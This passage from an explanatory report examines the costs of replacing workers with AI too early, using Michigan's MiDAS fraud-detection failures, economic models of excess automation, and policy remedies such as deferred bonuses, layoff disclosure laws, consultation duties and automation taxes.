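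The mistake also brought the airline money. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, so the airline sold two tickets because of the wrong answer. When failures raise revenue, a higher failure rate makes the AI look more profitable, at least until customers or regulators notice.

### False fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency collected far more from its computer's mistakes. In October 2013, it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which handled benefit claims and looked for fraud. Unlike today's AI, MiDAS followed fixed rules. For example, it made a finding of fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* on FindLaw.

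*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that the state added a 400% penalty to the amount of the alleged fraud, so someone accused of taking $1,000 would owe $5,000. The state could collect this from people's wages and tax refunds. The agency's funds from fines and recovered benefits grew from about $3m to more than $69m in little over a year. Managers defended the system despite internal warnings of problems.

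The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August or September 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share that the review reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

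The difference of 41 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the excess failure rate, because MiDAS started both kinds of case and the ones it passed to investigators may have differed from the rest. The investigators' own error rate was also very high, so adding a person did not make the process reliable.

The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from the state auditor's review of 22,000 findings, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The agency reversed about 70% of the findings covered by its larger review. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so they owed the overpayment but not the penalty.

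It is less clear how far MiDAS replaced staff. Charette reports that one aim of the system was to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. The agency laid off 432 people in 2012, expecting to save about $35m a year. But Wyant (2012) reported in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* that the agency needed fewer people because unemployment had fallen. Of the 432, 177 were temporary workers hired during the recession. If the agency expected MiDAS to do the others' work, their layoffs were anticipatory, since the system started a year later.

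In August 2012, before most of the cuts took effect, the agency answered fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls it received. Later, people accused by MiDAS also found that nobody answered the phone, and many learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline.

### Who paid for Michigan's mistakes

The people MiDAS wrongly accused were harmed first. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). One man told Bridge Michigan that the state had taken $14,000 of his pay.

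In 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8m that it should not have taken. Compensation for other harm took much longer. The state agreed to a $20m settlement in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost.

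But MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Michigan Public (2022) reports that only people whose money the state first took after a certain date were eligible.

Taxpayers funded the settlement. SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports that the state legislature set aside the $20m. The agency had expected to save $35m a year on staff, so the settlement equaled less than seven months of expected savings, though federal funds had paid for those jobs. Michigan also committed $78m to replace MiDAS, but it would have needed a new system eventually.

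The agency was short of money and owed the federal government $3.8bn in 2010, but because it was a public body, executive bonuses and share prices can't explain its mistake. As with a badly designed bonus, the gains from the system showed up quickly, while the harm from its errors fell on other people or came years later.

### What dismissed workers lose

Dismissed workers can lose income for years, whether or not the AI works. Using four decades of US data, Goldman Sachs found that people who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than those who lost jobs in more stable fields (Fortune, 2026). Their real earnings also fell by over 3% more when they found new jobs. Many moved into more routine work because technology had reduced the value of their skills.

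The real earnings of workers who lost their jobs to technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next ten years than those of people who had never lost a job, according to the technology news site AlgeriaTech. They grew 5 points less than those of workers who lost jobs for other reasons. Displaced workers aged 25 to 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

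According to the CHRO Association, the study followed more than 20,000 people in two long-running federal surveys and compared workers in shrinking, routine occupations with those in steadier ones. It did not identify workers whom a machine had replaced, so some of the gap may reflect other problems in those occupations or differences between the people who work in them.

Suppose each of the support company's 100 agents earns $48,000 a year, and a gap in earnings grows evenly to 10% over ten years. Each agent would lose $24,000 over the decade, and all 100 together would lose $2.4m. The $1.0m in severance covers less than half of that.

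Replacing the agents costs them $1.4m after severance. A well-timed replacement could impose the same loss, but society would get cheaper support in return. If the excess failure rate is 15%, society doesn't get that benefit, and the company would have kept the agents had it run the pilot. There is a 40% chance of that rate, so skipping the pilot costs the agents an expected $0.6m, which the company leaves out of its calculation.

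Workers might recover faster from a failed replacement than from a successful one, because employers still need their skills, but they may not get their old jobs back. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, points out that if employers move the restored jobs offshore or pay less for them, as Forrester expects, workers bear the cost of correcting the mistake. If the support company rebuilt its team offshore for half the old cost, it would save $3.0m a year even though its AI failed. But the company could have moved the work offshore without trying AI first, so the AI would not be the cause of all of the workers' losses.

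The few people who return to their old employer may do better, since those in Visier's records got a raise on average.

### What falls on remaining staff and taxpayers

Remaining employees may have to work overtime and deal with customers the AI has already frustrated. The company bears part of this burden when those employees resign or become less productive.

The government loses tax and pays unemployment benefits while the dismissed workers look for jobs. If taxes make up a quarter of the agents' $6.0m yearly cost and each agent is out of work for four months, the government loses $0.5m in tax. US states generally charge employers a higher unemployment tax after layoffs, which recovers part of the benefits but not the lost income tax.

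### What executives lose

Shareholders bear whatever losses the company can't pass on to others. Executives share those losses only through their own shares and bonuses. If the support company pays the full $50 per failure and the rate is 15%, replacing the agents at once costs shareholders $5.5m. An executive who owns 1% of the company loses $55,000. If customers bear half the cost of each failure, the company makes $0.5m over the two years, and the same executive gains $5,000.

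An executive could still lose a bonus or a job over a failed replacement, but there are no well-documented cases involving AI. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford all admitted mistakes, but there is no public evidence that any of their executives lost pay or position as a result. Such penalties may be more common than they appear, because companies rarely explain why they passed over a manager for promotion or paid a smaller bonus.

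In Michigan, the governor appointed new leaders, and by August 2017 the agency's director from the MiDAS years no longer ran it, which may have been a penalty for the scandal. Carr also describes changes of director in 2020 and 2021, but these came at least five years after the agency turned off automatic fraud findings, so they are weak evidence of what happened to the people responsible.

Michigan's officials did not personally pay damages in the main federal lawsuit against them. By 2023, only two supervisors and four claimants remained in that part of the case. FindLaw's text of the ruling shows that an appeals court granted the supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that the agency's notices and questionnaires were unlawful, partly because the four claimants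 had received notice and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. It did not decide whether the notices and questionnaires were lawful.

### How one company's layoffs can cost its rivals

Layoffs can also hurt companies that had no part in them, because dismissed workers have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, uses a mathematical model to show how this could lead companies to replace more workers than is good for them as a group.

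The model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm decides what share of its jobs, α, to give to AI. It uses these quantities:

- s is what a firm saves per job, meaning the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the spending that the whole industry loses when one worker loses a job.
- k measures how quickly automation gets harder. The cost of automating one more job is k × α, so it rises as a firm automates more.

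A firm keeps the whole saving s when it replaces a worker. But the worker's lost spending is spread over all the firms, so the firm bears only ℓ/N of it. Each firm therefore automates until

s − ℓ/N = k × α

If the firms could agree on a rate that maximised their combined profit, they would count all of the lost spending and stop when

s − ℓ = k × α

The difference between the two rates is the excess automation:

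ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of the wage, dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. At a wage of $60,000, a firm saves $42,000 per job. The dismissed worker also loses a net $42,000 and would have spent half of it on the industry's products, so ℓ, the industry's lost sales per job, is $21,000.

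When there are very many firms, each bears almost none of that $21,000. Each firm will then pay up to $42,000 to automate one more job, though the firms would do best as a group to stop at $21,000. They therefore automate twice the share of jobs that would be best for the group, or 70% instead of 35% if k is $60,000.

Competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would automate 35% of its jobs, because it would bear all of the lost spending. With two firms the share rises to 52.5%, and with seven it rises to 65%.

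At 70% automation, the firms in this example gain nothing. For every job they started with, they save $29,400, spend $14,700 on making the AI work and lose $14,700 in sales. At 35%, they would have gained $3,675 per job. Each firm still has a reason to go to 70%, because if it held back alone, it would give up savings without recovering the sales it lost when its rivals laid off workers.

The managers in this model serve their own shareholders perfectly, so changing their pay would not solve the problem. An investor who owned shares in every firm would want them all to hold back, but a manager paid for one firm's results would not.

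### Whether the trap is real

The basic model assumes that AI does every task as well as a person. It therefore explains how companies might replace too many workers, which a pilot would not prevent, but not why they would use AI that fails. The two problems can add up. If customers also bear the cost of the AI's mistakes, the saving s looks larger to the firm than it is for society.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how much income dismissed workers recover. The example assumes 30%, which looks low for people who find new jobs, since the workers Goldman studied were about 10% behind after ten years. If dismissed workers recovered 90%, ℓ would fall from $21,000 to $3,000, and the jointly best rate would rise to 65%, close to the 70% that firms would choose. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

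Recovery would probably be lower if many companies cut jobs at once and the workers competed for the same vacancies. It could rise again as people retrained, so the same replacements might do less harm if companies spread them over more years.

The model also leaves out much of what happens to the money that firms save. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to stories of collapsing demand, arguing that owners spend or invest their income and that lower costs reduce prices and lead people to buy more. Albrecht was responding to a different account of an AI crisis, an essay by Citrini Research, but the objection applies here too.

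In a version of Falk and Tsoukalas's model where owners spend some of their profits in the industry, firms still automate too much. In an example with seven firms whose owners spend half their profits there, the automation rate falls only from 65% to about 61%.

The point about prices is harder to answer. Firms in the model always sell everything they make, so weaker demand lowers the price instead of leaving goods unsold. The lower price hurts the firms but helps their customers. The paper measures losses in money wages and profits and leaves out the customers' gain, so part of the loss it counts may be a transfer to them.

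Governments and central banks can also replace lost spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a similar problem for the whole economy. In the model, AI shifts income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners, who save more of it. This can cause a slump with high unemployment if policy doesn't respond. But if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, investment rises and AI produces a boom.

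Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to this remedy. At first, the central bank may have to accept higher inflation, because employers need workers less and will hire everyone only if real wages fall. Wages in money terms adjust slowly, so prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the central bank can't set. Employment subsidies would help with both problems by making workers cheaper to employ and supporting their incomes. Fornaro and Wolf do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

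*The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not change how much firms automate. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects that this follows from the model's definition of the payment as a fixed sum that doesn't affect what dismissed workers do next. A basic income might let them retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise the share of income they recover. According to the paper, its result doesn't cover every kind of basic income.

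If the trap were already widespread, profits should be falling in industries where many companies lay people off. Layoffs are still too few to test this across the whole economy. Even if every worker in the 2026 job cuts attributed to AI had earned average pay and lost 70% of it, total US wages would fall by only about 0.06%. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking first at customer support, software services and back-office work in finance, where many competing firms are replacing workers at the same time.

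## Pay rules, disclosure and legal duties that could slow premature cuts

A remedy works only if it changes what caused the early job cuts. A better bonus formula can stop a manager from making cuts that hurt the owners, but it doesn't protect customers, because owners gain when customers bear the losses from the AI's mistakes.

Every remedy also risks delaying replacements that would have gone well. If the support company's AI has an excess failure rate of 5%, each year of delay costs the company $2.0m.

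### Bonuses that wait for the second year

If the support manager's bonus counted more costs over a longer time, the manager could come to prefer the pilot. With a bonus of 2% of adjusted profit:

| Bonus formula | Manager's expected gain from cutting at once instead of piloting |
|---|---|
| One year, without severance | +$76,000 |
| One year, with severance | +$56,000 |
| Two years, all costs, but a manager who leaves loses the second year (50% chance of leaving) | +$20,000 |
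| Two years, all costs, payable even after the manager leaves | −$16,000 |

Boards could spread severance over the years in which the company saves on wages, instead of leaving it out. When severance is $3.0m and everyone knows the excess failure rate is 5%, counting it all in the first year discourages a cut worth $1.0m to the company. If the board spread the severance over two years, the cut would raise first-year profit by $0.5m, and the manager would go ahead.

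The board could also hold back part of the manager's pay until it knows how well the AI serves customers. After an immediate cut, there is a 40% chance that the rate is 15% and the manager loses the money. A pilot avoids this risk because the company would keep its agents. To outweigh the $76,000, the board would have to hold back more than $190,000, which is probably more than most support managers' bonuses. Someone outside the department should measure the service and score the hardest cases separately.

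Boards can do all this without a new law. Haggerty notes that AI investments may take several years to show results, but finds that most companies that include AI in their pay plans reward adoption and transformation rather than measurable financial outcomes.

### Shares that executives can't sell yet

Changing the bonus does less to restrain chief executives, who are paid mostly in shares. Replacing the agents at once adds a dollar to first-year profit for every $1.21 it loses later. In Stein's model, with a required return of 10%, an executive would refuse that trade only if they planned to sell less than about 5% of their shares that year. The limit is below 2% where investors treat profit as a strong guide to the future.

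An executive whose shares vest evenly over ten years can still sell 10% of them each year. A long average vesting period therefore protects the company less than a rule that bars executives from selling shares until the results of a job cut are known. If the rule continues to apply after executives leave, it also covers those who leave before the results are known.

The UK Corporate Governance Code asks listed companies to make executive directors wait at least five years before selling share awards, and to have a policy on the shares those directors must keep after leaving. Companies can depart from the Code if they explain why. US companies mostly set their own terms.

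*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) provides some of the best evidence for longer-term pay. It compared companies whose shareholders narrowly approved proposals for such pay with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. Chance largely decides close votes, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. The companies that approved the proposals became more valuable and more profitable, and invested more in innovation, but the study did not cover layoffs. However, executives place less value on distant and uncertain pay, so companies have to promise more of it.

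### Why the US clawback rule misses failed layoffs

Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover, or "claw back", executive pay that was based on wrong accounts. When a company has to correct its published results, it must calculate what its top executives would have earned over the previous three years on the corrected figures. It must then recover any excess, even from executives who did nothing wrong.

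When a replacement fails, the company's figures are usually still correct. Wage costs fell in the first year and the cost of losing customers came in the second, so the first year's bonus was correct and there is nothing to recover. The rule also covers only top executives, so it would not apply to the support manager.

Accounting clawbacks may even encourage early cuts. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that executives at companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks did less to raise profit through accounting choices, but more through real decisions such as cutting discretionary spending.

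A board can write a broader clawback policy, but it has to choose the trigger carefully. If rehiring triggers the clawback, a manager has a reason to leave bad AI in place. If any failure triggers it, the company also punishes a manager who cut jobs on good evidence and had bad luck. A fairer trigger would be skipping a required test or hiding its results. Holding pay back is also easier than recovering it after it has been spent.

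### Replacing the agents in stages

A company can also limit the damage by replacing workers in stages and deciding beforehand what would make it stop.

The support company could start by running the AI in parallel with its agents. Both answer the same sample of contacts, but customers see only the agents' answers, and reviewers score the answers without knowing which are the AI's. Before the trial begins, the company writes down the highest excess failure rate it will accept. The break-even rate of 9% is too high, because the company also has to recover $1.0m in severance, which it can do over two years only if the excess failure rate is below 8%. A written limit makes it harder for a manager who wants the cut to explain away a result of 10%.

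Parallel running doesn't show which customers call back or leave. To learn that, the company could let the AI handle a tenth of contacts alone and follow those customers for several months.

A company can combine the trial with the first cuts by not replacing agents who leave. If 20 of the 100 agents leave over a year and the AI takes over their work, it handles an average of 10% of contacts, which gains $0.2m if the rate is 5% and loses $0.3m if it is 15%. At the end of the year, the company knows the rate and either dismisses the other 80 agents, paying $0.8m in severance, or spends $0.3m hiring 20 new ones. Over two years, this plan has an expected value of $0.6m, compared with $0.4m for the pilot. It works less well where few people leave, because the company learns more slowly.

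Some agents may be worth keeping permanently. If exceptions account for most of the AI's failures, as in the earlier example with a 15% rate, keeping 20 agents to handle them turns a loss of $3.0m a year into a gain of $1.6m. If exceptions take twice as long as routine contacts, the company needs 33 agents and gains $0.8m. These agents can also take back work if a new version of the AI performs worse.

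Rodríguez Arias and colleagues build similar decision points into their procedure. The expected net benefit of automation must be at least 15% before the company assesses its wider risks, and even approved replacements are reviewed every quarter. The procedure also gives a warning when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, unless regulation requires a person to be involved. They tried it on stylised roles, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents bad layoffs.

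### Making employers say when AI is the reason

Investors and officials can't judge an AI layoff unless they know AI was involved. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its mass layoff notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and if so, which technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none cited AI.

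That is unlikely to be chance if AI layoffs are at all common. Nationally, employers blamed AI for about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. If 5% of companies should have ticked the box, the chance that a sample of 160 would include none of them is well below 0.1%, but if only 1% should have, it is about 20%.

Employers may be more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when speaking to investors than when speaking to the state. *SB 951* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders."

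Other lawmakers now want more detail. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the rules in three states and a bill in Congress. *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a second federal bill, and *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (Post-Journal, 2026) covers a broader bill in New York.

| Rule or bill | What employers would report | Status |
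|---|---|---|
| New York notice form | Whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Which job functions AI will take over, if it is a substantial cause of a mass layoff | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
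| New York AI Labor Information Act | AI's yearly effect on hiring and business practices, at companies with more than 50 employees | Passed both houses in June 2026, unsigned in late August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Introduced in December 2025, discussed at a Senate hearing in July 2026 |

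In August, the New York act's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Both federal bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

California's amendment to its WARN Act should delay few replacements. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the amendment leaves the 60-day notice period, coverage and penalties unchanged. The civil penalty is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days, though an employer that gives no notice may also owe back pay. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the amendment over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

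CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that lawmakers dropped stronger duties from the bill. Earlier versions gave displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other jobs there, and required employers to tell the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for a role. Without the second duty, the law will miss much of AI's effect on jobs, since executives expect most of that effect to come from reduced hiring. But if an employer avoids the notice by cutting staff through attrition, the cut is easier to undo than a layoff.

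An early draft of the law covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI. The committee agreed with a business group that probably no layoff would meet that standard. The final law covers layoffs that AI causes "in whole or in substantial part", though employers can still dispute what is substantial. At the Senate hearing, the economic researcher Carol Rogers asked for standard definitions so that figures from different places could be compared.

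None of these notices would show whether a cut was premature unless employers also reported how long they had tested the AI and how its failure rate compared with the staff's. A second notice a year later could show whether they had refilled the jobs.

### Consulting workers before the decision

Workers often know about problems that don't show up in managers' records. At Commonwealth Bank, the union knew that calls were increasing when the bank said they were falling. A duty to consult workers brings out this knowledge before jobs are cut, so it helps most when managers are honestly mistaken or would rather not ask.

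Suppose consultation delays the support company's replacement by three months. If the AI is good, the delay costs $0.5m. If the AI is bad and consultation stops the cut, the company avoids a loss of $5.5m. At the original odds, consultation is worthwhile if it exposes more than about one in seven bad AI systems.

Employers in the European Union already have to consult workers' representatives about collective redundancies. A revised directive strengthens European works councils, which represent staff at large companies operating in several EU countries. Stan reports that these companies will have to consult in good time before they decide, and that fines must take their turnover into account. Member states have until 1 January 2028 to put the directive into national law. The councils can give an opinion but can't veto a cut. Cuts to a support desk in a single country would normally fall under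 national rules.

Under British law, an employer that fails to consult before mass redundancies can owe each worker up to 180 days' pay, a maximum that doubled in April 2026. For 100 agents earning $48,000 a year each, the maximum would be about $2.4m.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews research on worker representation in company decisions, mostly in Europe. It finds that representation generally has small or zero effects on companies and workers. Consultation therefore seems unlikely to hold back much useful automation, but it may not stop many bad cuts either.

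### Making companies pay for their AI's mistakes

Customers need a different remedy. When they bear half of the $50 cost of each failure, the company's break-even rate is 18%. If one customer in a hundred recovers the lost $25, the rate falls only to 17.8%. Individual claims would lower it to 9% only if courts awarded each successful customer $2,500, a hundred times their loss.

Regulators can get the same result with ordinary refunds by ordering companies to repay everyone affected. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover refunds that a chatbot wrongly refuses. The rules, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, make producers liable for defective software, including AI, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

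Companies should be equally liable for mistakes made by people and by AI. If a company had to compensate customers only for AI's mistakes, it might keep its human agents even when they made more mistakes than the AI.

### Charging employers for layoffs

The United States already charges employers for some of the cost of layoffs through experience rating, which raises their unemployment insurance tax when more of their former workers claim benefits. But most states cap the tax. California, for example, taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, at no more than 6.2%. If a company already paying the top rate dismisses 100 workers and each draws $450 a week for 17 weeks, they receive $765,000 in benefits and the company pays no extra tax.

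In *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance*, Topel (1983) estimated that such gaps in experience rating accounted for about 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs. Card and Levine (1994) also found more temporary layoffs where experience rating was weaker, especially in recessions. Employers expect to recall workers they lay off temporarily, but usually not workers they replace with AI, so the effect on AI layoffs could be smaller.

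If the support company had to repay the full $765,000, replacing its agents at once would be worth −$1.2m. But the pilot's value over two years would also fall, from $0.4m to about −$0.1m, so a company looking only that far ahead would not run it. Over three years, the pilot would still be worth $1.1m. The charge would mainly prevent replacements that take a long time to pay off.

If every layoff carries a charge, nobody needs to prove that AI was the cause. But employers may respond in ways other than keeping workers. Anderson and Meyer (2000) found that after Washington State introduced experience rating in the 1980s, unemployment claims fell but the state denied more of them. Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found that when US courts made dismissals riskier for employers, factories used more capital per worker and became less productive. Higher layoff charges could similarly lead companies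 to use AI instead of hiring people they might later have to dismiss.

More generous unemployment benefits don't make employers more careful about layoffs unless employers pay for them. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. This would help dismissed workers even if it didn't change employers' decisions.

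### Taxing automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax to address the harm that one company's layoffs do to its rivals' sales. For each automated job, a firm would pay the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms:

tax per job = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In the earlier example, the industry loses $21,000 in sales for each job automated. With seven firms, the tax is $18,000 per automated job, and each firm automates 35% of its jobs instead of 65%. The 35% rate is the best one for the firms as a group.

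Falk and Tsoukalas find that the alternatives they examine do less to reduce automation. A tax on profits takes the same share of a firm's profit however much it automates, so the most profitable choice stays the same. In their example, giving workers a fifth of profits would lower automation only from 65% to 64.5%. A voluntary agreement between firms would fail because each could earn more by breaking it.

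The government could spend the tax revenue on retraining. If dismissed workers then recovered 90% of their income instead of 30%, the right tax would fall to about $2,600. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy. The government would therefore have to keep estimating how well workers recover, and could mistakenly tax automation that it should encourage.

The proposed tax is also very large. In the example, AI costs $18,000 per job, so the tax doubles its price. If the support company paid $18,000 a year in tax for each of its 100 replaced agents, it would lose $1.8m of the $2.0m it gains each year from good AI. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023), which studies the different problem of inequality, estimates that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7%.

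Officials would also struggle to decide what to tax. A new company that uses AI from the start has no replaced workers to count, and an established one can buy the same service from a foreign supplier. Employers have left New York's boxes unticked, which suggests they would seldom volunteer that they owed the tax. A tax on all AI use would be easier to collect but would discourage AI that helps people do their jobs.

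Even a perfectly measured tax would be poorly suited to discouraging premature replacement, because a company would pay the same tax on AI it had tested for a year as on AI that nobody had tested.

In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, if the payments depended on profits, they would not directly reduce automation, but spending them on retraining could reduce the harm.

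### The case for leaving companies alone

Companies already have strong reasons to avoid bad cuts. Replacing the agents at once costs the support company's owners $5.5m if the AI is bad, and investors generally don't reward AI layoffs. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed course without any rule about AI, and other companies could learn from their mistakes. Delay can also be expensive. Based on Block's estimate of its savings, a compulsory six-month trial would have cost it about $425m.

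Rules also become outdated quickly when AI is improving fast. Suppose a law made every company like the support company run a year-long pilot. If 40% of them would otherwise install bad AI, the law produces an average gain of $0.8m per company. If better models reduce that share to 10%, it produces an average loss of about $1.5m. The law does more harm than good once the share falls below about 29%, and lawmakers are unlikely to notice and repeal it in time. California's new law will take effect nine months after the governor signed it, and AI developers will probably release several new models in that time.

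This argument is convincing where a company's mistakes hurt the company itself and it can see them, but much weaker where they hurt customers. Companies also learn little from rivals that quietly reverse their cuts. Finally, the argument assumes that boards hold managers responsible, and there is little public evidence of this in AI cases.

Outdated rules are an easier problem to solve. A charge for each failure costs a company less as its AI improves, whereas a compulsory waiting period delays good and bad AI equally. If the support company had to repay customers $25 for every extra failure, it would pay $3.75m a year at an excess failure rate of 15% and $0.25m at 1%.
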